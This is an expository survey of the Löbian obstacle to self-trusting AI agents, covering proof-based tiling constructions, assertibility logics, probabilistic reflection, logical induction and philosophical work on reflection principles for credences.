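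Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave an endless sequence in which each theory proves the next one sound. According to Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, their theories are consistent but unsound. Visser's theories are also consistent but unsound, and Łełyk and Walsh note that some of the false theorems are existential sentences like "this program stops". If a computer could simulate the robots, "someone presses the button at some time" is a sentence of this kind. A robot using such a theory could therefore prove that someone will press the button even if nobody ever does.

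Working with Paul Christiano at a December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein repaired the chain by requiring less trust. The nth theory is Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom, which states that the next theory is consistent unless n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are sound.

Consistency is enough when the goal is a universal sentence, such as "nobody drops the block at any time". If the sentence were false, someone would drop the block at some time, and the successor's theory could establish this by calculation and so refute the sentence. So if the successor's theory is consistent and proves the sentence, the sentence is true. Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of such a goal.

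Fallenstein and Soares extend this to an agent that adds up rewards over time, provided the expected rewards are computable and later rewards are discounted so that the total stays finite. "The new plan is at least as good as the old one" then becomes a universal sentence about pairs of times. For any two times, the new plan's total reward up to the first, plus the most that could be earned after it, is at least the old plan's total reward up to the second.

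Each robot's theory in Fallenstein's chain still proves slightly more than its successor's, because it proves that the successor's theory is consistent. But ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

If each robot in an endless chain writes the axioms for the next, a computer can list the whole chain by simulating the robots. Łełyk and Walsh report that there is such a chain in which every existential sentence a theory proves is true, and each theory proves this about the next one. In the button example, a robot that waits because its theory proves that someone will press the button would then always be right.

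Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh had already proved that no such chain exists for sentences one level more complex, such as "there is a day after which nobody ever drops a block". The 2025 paper shows that some sequences too complex for a computer to list reach that level, but whether one exists depends on how we describe the sequence in arithmetic. A robot that has to write down its successor's axioms could not follow such a sequence anyway.

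The robots are also limited in what they can know about their own chain. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay proved that if a computer can list the chain and its theories are consistent, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that every theory in it proves the next one consistent. Each robot may therefore be able to approve its successor even though Peano arithmetic cannot prove that this will continue.

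### One theory with an unspecified number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction is parametric polymorphism, which takes its name from programs that work for data of any type. Every robot uses the same theory. Its language contains a constant κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms never specify. In a simple version of the idea, the theory has this axiom for every formula φ(κ):

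If κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

A robot may take an action if the theory proves that nobody will drop the block for κ steps afterward. Suppose a robot considers spending one step switching on a successor that follows the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the successor will act only on a proof that κ safe steps will follow its action. Given that such a proof exists, the axiom lets the first robot conclude that κ − 1 safe steps will follow. Adding the step spent switching on the successor gives κ safe steps, so the first robot can approve the action. The successor can approve another robot in the same way, and the chain can continue indefinitely.

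Induction shows that the theory is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If every theorem is true when κ is n, the new axioms are also true when κ is n + 1, because they only require theorems to be true when κ is n. An action that passes the test is therefore safe for any number of steps.

The theory also avoids Löb's theorem. For a sentence that doesn't mention κ, it proves that the sentence is true if provable, but only on the assumption that κ > 0. It cannot prove that assumption, which is false when κ is 0. The designers have to leave the value of κ unspecified, because if the theory proved κ = 7, the axiom would imply κ − 1 = 7, a contradiction.

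In this version the robot never proves outright that nobody will ever drop the block. We can conclude this because we know that the theorems hold for every κ, a fact the robot cannot prove. The test also works only for goals of avoiding something. A robot could not prove "Someone presses the button within κ steps" for an unspecified κ, because the statement is false when κ is 0.

### Acting on what is assertible

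*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) begins with a simpler case. A machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved φ, the machine knows that φ is provable but cannot conclude φ. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

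Letting the machine act on □φ ("φ is provable") whenever it may act on φ would not cover everything it might prove that ought to count as permission. It might prove "φ or □φ" without proving either φ or □φ. Or it might prove that each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on is provable, when its permission to act requires the single sentence "φ(n) for every n". Deleting □ wherever it occurs would be a mistake, because this can turn a theorem into a false sentence. Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1", which would become "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1".

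Weaver's solution adds a predicate A, where Aφ means that φ is assertible, or has a perfect rational justification. His principles include φ → Aφ and a form of distribution, and A also distributes over "or" and "for every n". They do not include Aφ → φ, since anyone who accepted it would be endorsing all justifications at once, including any that rely on Aφ → φ itself. His logic is intuitionistic, so it does not assume "φ or not φ" for sentences that contain A.

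The sentence λ ↔ ¬Aλ, a version of the knower sentence, is then harmless. If λ holds, so does ¬Aλ, but λ → Aλ also gives Aλ, so the theory proves ¬λ. Deriving a contradiction would also require Aλ → λ. With "Aλ or not Aλ", the theory could prove that a contradiction is assertible, which is nearly as bad.

Weaver shows that his system proves, in one general statement, that every sentence it proves is assertible, and also that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the system proves □φ → Aφ but not □φ → φ. The designers then add a rule that if φ permits an action, so does Aφ. The machine can then act on its assistant's report, and in the two harder cases it can derive Aφ and A(φ(n) for every n).

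The last step of trust is now in the rule for acting rather than in the theory. To justify the rule, Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves Aφ for a false arithmetical φ. Consistency is not enough, because if we start from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve than an assistant. If the successor acts on proofs that its action makes G assertible, the first robot can prove only that switching on the successor makes "G is assertible" assertible, written AAG. Each further generation adds another A. Weaver therefore lets robot i act if it proves G with κᵢ copies of A in front, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, since a whole number cannot be reduced by one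 forever. The equations are still consistent, because a proof can use only finitely many of them.

Weaver admits that this has a nonstandard flavour and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution. His rule also does not prevent procrastination. If each robot can show that the next one will do something, every robot may switch on the next without any of them ever achieving G.

### Must an agent prove that it is sound?

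People rely on their own reasoning without having proved it sound. Some critics conclude that the obstacle comes from wrongly demanding such a proof. Soundness concerns how a theory's symbols relate to the world, which the theory's axioms cannot settle. On this view, a robot has to reason soundly but need not prove that it does. It trusts T through a belief it holds outside T, and that belief covers any proof in T, whoever finds it.

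Others question whether this robot would act differently. If its theory and its rule for acting stay the same, it still lacks the proof that the rule requires, so it will not switch on its successor. If "T is sound" becomes an axiom, the robot reasons in a stronger theory that proves T sound but cannot prove its own soundness, which is one step in a descending chain of theories. If the axiom instead says that the whole new theory is sound, including the axiom itself, that theory is inconsistent.

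The critics can answer that the successor needs no beliefs about soundness, as long as the proofs it produces in T are correct. This is right for an assistant that only finds proofs. But a successor that must approve its own successors needs the same trust as its builder, and will then act on conclusions that T does not prove.

The designers could instead let every robot switch on any successor that acts only on proofs in T and follows this same rule, without requiring a proof that T is sound. If T is in fact sound and the goal is never to drop the block, a line of such robots is safe, because every action except switching on a successor has its own proof. But if the goal is to press a button, each robot can leave the task to its successor, and the button may never be pressed. The robots also cannot adopt a better theory or a different design, because the designers decided in advance which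 successors are acceptable.

Another objection is that proofs are the wrong tool for a robot in the physical world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that any conclusion about the environment depends on assumed probabilities, including the probability that the agent's memory is reliable, and infers that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistics. Fallenstein and Soares agree that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the environment, but they expect self-improving systems to use it on their successors' source code, where they want very high confidence. An agent could also weigh arguments that fall short of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) finds it plausible that such an agent could trust itself, but adds that nobody can investigate this properly until it is clearer how the agent would work.

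### From the Gödel machine to empirical tests

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the best-known design for a program that improves itself by proof. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Fallenstein and Soares argue that this design meets the Löbian obstacle. If a Gödel machine considers switching to another one with the same theory, it cannot prove that the theory is consistent, and a machine with an inconsistent theory could justify any action.

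The obstacle can also keep the machine from changing at all. Before it rewrites itself, the machine has to prove that the rewrite is strictly better than staying the same. But it cannot rule out that its present theory is inconsistent, and if it were, the unchanged machine might happen to "prove" that the best possible action is best, and take it. So it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

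Recent self-modifying systems use tests instead of proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code, producing a growing tree of modified versions. Earlier methods usually expanded the versions that scored highest on programming benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score is a poor guide to how well it can improve itself, so they judge an agent by how well its descendants do.

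Löb's theorem does not apply to this procedure, because no agent has to prove anything about its successors. But the tests directly cover only the tasks and descendants that someone has tried. The robot must judge a successor's actions that nobody has seen yet, and a benchmark score supports a conclusion about those actions only if they resemble the ones tested.

### Trust as not wanting to interfere

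Abram Demski, who has continued the work on tiling, wrote that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach" in the discussion of *Seeking collaborators*, his call for a research project that ran in early 2025. He prefers agents that maximise expected utility, and thinks designers should try to prove safety properties of a whole system instead of requiring a proof that each action is safe.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it does not prefer to modify the other agent. A design tiles if an agent of that design trusts its later self. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before making its observation.

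If only outward behaviour matters, an agent that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. This follows almost immediately, because any plan that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it. But such an agent has already decided everything its later self will do, so it does not need to trust that self. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required a tiling result to allow for a successor whose actions the first agent cannot predict.

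Demski and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that chooses each response separately. It knows that its later self will pick whatever action has the highest expected utility, but not which action that is. Under several assumptions, they prove that this agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. One assumption is that a self-modification can change only a single response, and another rules out coordination failures. For example, an agent might get $10 for pressing a green button twice and $5 for pressing a red one twice, with its memory of the first press erased. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, so it would gain by modifying itself.

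The most demanding assumption is that the agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best action it could now pick for its later self. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption by letting the agent's estimate fall short by up to some amount ε. The agent then never prefers a self-modification by more than ε, provided the same ε covers every self-modification it could make.

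This agent needs to believe that its later choices will be good, but it does not need □φ → φ. The proof also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

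## Degrees of belief in place of proof

Most of the agents so far either believe a sentence or do not, but Demski and colleagues' agent has degrees of belief. These might avoid the obstacle, since being 90% sure of a conclusion is a weaker claim than having proved it, but setting a threshold for belief is not enough. Suppose the robot believes φ when its probability for φ, written P(φ), is above 0.9, and trusts whatever it believes. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence κ equivalent to "my probability for κ is not above 0.9". If the robot accepts "if my probability for κ is above 0.9, then κ", it can prove κ by the first two steps of Montague's argument. It then gives κ probability 1, which contradicts κ.

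A robot is reliable if nine in ten of the things it is 90% sure of are true, so being 90% sure of φ does not justify inferring φ. Self-trust about degrees of belief should therefore link probabilities to other probabilities, not to truth.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a principle of this kind in 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Their agent spreads a total probability of 1 over the models of its theory, and P(φ) is the share on models where φ is true. Theorems therefore get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) and P(¬φ) add up to 1. Such probabilities are called coherent. The agent's language also has a symbol for P, which applies to names of sentences.

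Ideally, the agent would know its own probabilities exactly. For any sentence φ and fractions a and b, it would be certain that P(φ) lies strictly between a and b if and only if P(φ) does. The *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why this is impossible. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "my probability for H is below 1". Then P(H) would be below 1 if and only if the agent was certain that it was, which is equivalent to being certain of H. So P(H) would be below 1 if and only if it was equal to 1, which is a contradiction.

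Christiano and colleagues therefore kept only one direction:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.7, the agent is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.6999 and 0.7001, and within any other margin around 0.7, however small, but it need not be certain that the value is exactly 0.7. This probabilistic reflection principle is closer to positive introspection than to factivity, because it leads from a fact about the agent's probabilities to a belief about them.

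Now let G be equivalent to "my probability for G is below 0.5".

| If P(G) is | The agent is certain that | So P(G) has to be |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | P(G) is below 0.5, and therefore that G is true | 1 |
| above 0.5 | P(G) is above 0.5, and therefore that G is false | 0 |
| exactly 0.5 | P(G) is as close to 0.5 as we like | anything from 0 to 1 |

The sentence G is equivalent to "P(G) is below 0.5", and the agent can consistently give it only probability 0.5. The agent cannot be certain of this exact value, because it would then be certain that P(G) is not below 0.5, and would give G probability 0. Instead, it gives probability 0.5 to P(G) being very slightly below 0.5, and 0.5 to P(G) being exactly 0.5 or very slightly above. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced the result, describes the same response to a sentence with a threshold of 30%. The agent answers with a definite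 yes when asked whether its probability for that sentence is above 0.2999.

### Why such probabilities exist

The existence proof extends the last column of the table to all sentences at once. For any coherent assignment of probabilities, some statements of the form "the probability of φ is between a and b" are true. The assignment's *replies* are the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to all of these true statements. An assignment that is one of its own replies satisfies the reflection principle.

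For G alone, we can draw the replies as a graph. The reply is 1 for every value below 0.5 and 0 for every value above 0.5, and a vertical line at 0.5 joins the two. The graph has to cross the diagonal, where the reply equals the original value, and it crosses at 0.5. Without the vertical line, it would jump over the diagonal, much as the knower equation made x alternate between true and false.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalises this picture to infinitely many sentences. It requires that the average of two replies is also a reply, that every assignment has a reply, and that the graph includes its boundary. The principle's strict inequalities guarantee the last condition, because a value strictly between a and b stays there if we change it slightly. The proof would fail if the principle used "at most" instead of "less than".

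The proof shows that a suitable P exists but not how to calculate one, and no computer could. If a computer could calculate P to any desired accuracy, it could go through all sentences in order and accept either φ or ¬φ each time, keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far above zero. The result would be a complete, consistent and decidable theory containing arithmetic, which essential undecidability rules out. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* therefore warned that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and had worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it.

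### Certain of something false

The sentence H means that P(H) is below 1. If P(H) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that fact and therefore certain of H, which would make P(H) equal to 1. This is a contradiction, so P(H) must be 1. H is therefore false, and the agent is certain of something false about itself.

The agent is also certain that P(H) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. It is therefore certain that P(H) is below 1 by less than any ordinary fraction. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this to prove that if the theory contains Peano arithmetic, the agent assigns probability 0 to the claim that the whole numbers are the ordinary ones. Gorbow's theory KT has a similar defect. The paper's proof depends on countable additivity, the rule that an agent certain of every statement in an infinite list is certain of all of them together.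 Without that rule, one can keep a version of the reflection principle and use only models with ordinary numbers.

The agent also cannot accept its own reflection principle in full, even though the principle is true of it. Suppose the agent were certain of the principle and also knew that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities. It is already certain that P(H) is below 1. By the principle, it would conclude that it is certain of this, and hence that P(H) is 1, contradicting its certainty that P(H) is below 1. Alexander's agent is in a similar position, since it is factive but does not know that it is.

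### Löb's theorem with a margin of error

Löb's theorem fails when provability is replaced by high probability. A consistent theory that contains the rules of probability proves that P(⊥) is 0. It therefore proves "if my probability for ⊥ is at least 0.9, then ⊥", but it does not prove ⊥.

To see where Löb's proof breaks down, suppose the agent accepts "if my probability for φ is at least 0.9, then φ". Let L be equivalent to "if my probability for L is at least 0.95, then φ". If the agent's probability for L is at least 0.951, it can be certain that this probability is at least 0.95. Its probability for φ is then at least 0.951, so φ is true. This proves "if my probability for L is at least 0.951, then φ". The same argument works for any threshold above 0.95, but proving L requires a threshold of exactly 0.95, and the agent cannot be certain that a probability of exactly 0.95 is not slightly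 lower.

Payor's lemma carries over more easily. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* reads □x as "my probability for x is above c", for a fixed c between 0 and 1. Distribution fails on this reading, since two beliefs held with probability above 0.9 guarantee only that their joint consequence has probability above 0.8. But the lemma's proof never combines two beliefs; it uses necessitation and the weaker rule that if x → y is a theorem, then so is "y is at least as probable as x". The post leaves open whether the full set of probability axioms is consistent when the agent knows them as facts about itself.

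Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to settle this by deriving the rules within Christiano and colleagues' logic. He treated "φ has probability 1" as equivalent to "φ is a theorem". A commenter on Kumar's post objected that H is a counterexample, because it has probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused". If we replace "theorem" with "certainty" throughout, the lemma could show at most that the members of a group are certain they will all cooperate, and an agent of this kind can be certain of something false.

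A rough draft, *Probabilistic logic less than greater than oracles*, suggests basing the lemma on reflective oracles instead. These are idealised devices that answer whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above or below p, and may answer at random if it is exactly p. More recently, *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists an open problem about proof length rather than probabilities, which asks how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given a short proof of □φ → φ.

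### A computable reasoner that learns to trust itself

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) drops the requirement that probabilities be right from the start, and so gives an algorithm that a computer can run. Each day the algorithm assigns probabilities to sentences, while a separate, slower process lists theorems. Each probability serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices against which no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

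The algorithm simulates the traders and searches for prices at which they have almost nothing to gain. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the rules require every strategy to respond continuously to prices. A trader cannot, for example, switch abruptly from buying to selling when the price reaches 50 cents. For the sentence "on day n, my probability for this sentence is below 0.5", the inductor's probability on day n approaches 0.5 as n grows. The price is eventually so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

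An inductor whose theory is Peano arithmetic also learns to trust Peano arithmetic, within limits. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. But its probability that no such proof of any length exists approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor therefore never becomes certain of □⊥ → ⊥, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

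Its trust in itself takes another form. Suppose a robot of this kind now thinks it 30% likely that a certain program never drops a block in its first million steps. We ask how likely it would think this if it learned that in a year's time it will be more than 95% sure. By Garrabrant and colleagues' self-trust theorem, a mature inductor answers with at least about 95%. In rough form:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

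This is stronger than expecting one's probability to stay the same on average. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) illustrates this with a reasoner that gives φ probability 0.5 but distrusts its later beliefs. It might, for example, expect to become certain of φ if φ is false, and certain of ¬φ if φ is true. Its expected later probability is still 0.5, yet it thinks its later self will always be wrong.

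The sharp condition "P_later(φ) > p" causes trouble when φ is about P_later(φ). Let φ be equivalent to "my later probability for φ will be below 0.5". If the inductor learned that its later probability would be 0.5 or more, it should conclude that φ is false and answer 0, not 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a weight w that is 0 when the later probability is at most p, 1 when it is above p + δ, and rises steadily in between. The exact theorem compares two expected values, counting φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if not:

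the expected value of φ × w is at least about p times the expected value of w.

The inductor can thus defer to its later self in general and still recognise that it would know better in the paradoxical case.

"At least about" means any shortfall shrinks to zero as the days pass. The theorem applies to efficiently computable sequences of sentences, one for each day, and guarantees nothing about a single sentence on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence bounds are poor and call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". A robot deciding today whether to switch on a successor could not tell from the theorem whether it had been running long enough for the shortfall to be small.

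The self-trust theorem lets the robot pass only from expecting to assign φ a high probability later to assigning it a high probability now. Löb's theorem does not apply to this step, as it would to the step from "I will prove φ" to φ, which a proof of soundness would allow. The inductor also does not have to believe a general statement about its own reliability. Garrabrant and colleagues proved the self-trust theorem by reasoning about the algorithm from outside it, assuming that the theory it learns from is consistent.

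### Deference to one's future credences

The self-trust theorem resembles a principle, also called "Reflection", that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Van Fraassen's principle concerns a single person's credences, or degrees of belief. If Ann supposes that her credence in φ will be x tomorrow, then on that supposition her credence in φ today should also be x.

| Principle | What it links |
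|---|---|
| Factivity, □φ → φ | Belief and truth |
| Christiano and colleagues' reflection principle | A present probability and present beliefs about it |
| Van Fraassen's Reflection | Present credences and later credences |

Reflection follows from the ordinary rules of probability if Ann knows that she will change her credences only by updating correctly on new evidence. It fails when she expects something else to change them. Suppose Ann can see that the shop is shut today, but knows that a drug will erase the memory overnight. Tomorrow she will remember only that the shop shuts one day in seven, so her credence that it was shut today will be 1/7. Reflection would require her to lower her credence to 1/7 now, even though she can see that the shop is shut.

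Monton (2002) discusses a less obvious case, Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters wake Beauty on Monday and then give her a drug that makes her forget waking. They toss a fair coin and wake her again on Tuesday only if it lands tails. On Sunday her credence in heads is 1/2. Adam Elga argued that when she wakes on Monday, not knowing the day, her credence should be 1/3. She can foresee this on Sunday, so if Elga is right, she violates Reflection without making a mistake.

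van Fraassen (1995) compares most such examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair his judgement, and responds with a more general treatment. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes the original principle to cover only learning and other favourable changes of belief. On that reading Ann has no reason to defer to tomorrow's credence. Logical inductors meet this condition by design, since they never forget what they have learned. But the theorem is about what the algorithm would output, and a robot with a damaged memory may output something else.

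### When a credence changes the facts

Van Fraassen's principle assumes that credences should be coherent. Michael Caie uses the sentence G to challenge this. Suppose Ann can tell exactly what her credences are, so that G is true if and only if her credence in G is below 0.5. We measure her inaccuracy by squaring the distance of each credence from the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding the squares for G and ¬G.

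The best coherent choice is 0.5 for both G and ¬G. G is then false, and the total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If Ann instead gives 0.5 to G and 1 to ¬G, G is still false, but the total is only 0.25. These credences are more accurate, but they add up to 1.5, which breaks the rules of probability. Philosophers often defend those rules by arguing that following them makes credences more accurate, but in this case following them makes Ann's credences less accurate.

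Betting arguments have a similar problem. If Ann is willing to buy or sell bets at her credences, anyone who knows her credence in G can take her money. If it is 0.5 or more, G is false, so they sell her a bet on G. If it is lower, G is true, so they buy one from her. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, describes a third argument for coherence, van Fraassen's, which Caie also challenges. The argument requires that an agent's credences could match how often things turn out true in some suitably extended set of cases.

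Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-referential probability*, replies that Ann should judge other credences by her present ones, instead of letting each option change whether G is true. If she now gives G and ¬G 0.5 each, she expects those credences to be the most accurate. But by the same squared measure, an agent that starts with any other coherent credence also expects its own to be the most accurate, so this test alone does not lead anyone to 0.5. Campbell-Moore also suggests that Ann should not bet according to her credences in this case. That is reasonable advice for Ann, but a robot that maximises expected utility treats every choice as a bet of this kind, so its designer would have to specify which probabilities it should not act on.

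Caie's argument requires Ann to know her exact credence, and Christiano and colleagues' agent cannot know its own. Others drop the assumption that she must have an exact credence. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement about G. In the semantics of *How to express self-referential probability*, some sentences receive only a range of probabilities. The paper also states introspection with a truth predicate, much as Gorbow does with factivity. If it is true that φ has a given probability, the agent is certain that this is *true*. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) instead keeps classical logic throughout and examines which laws a probability predicate can obey when it applies to sentences about itself.
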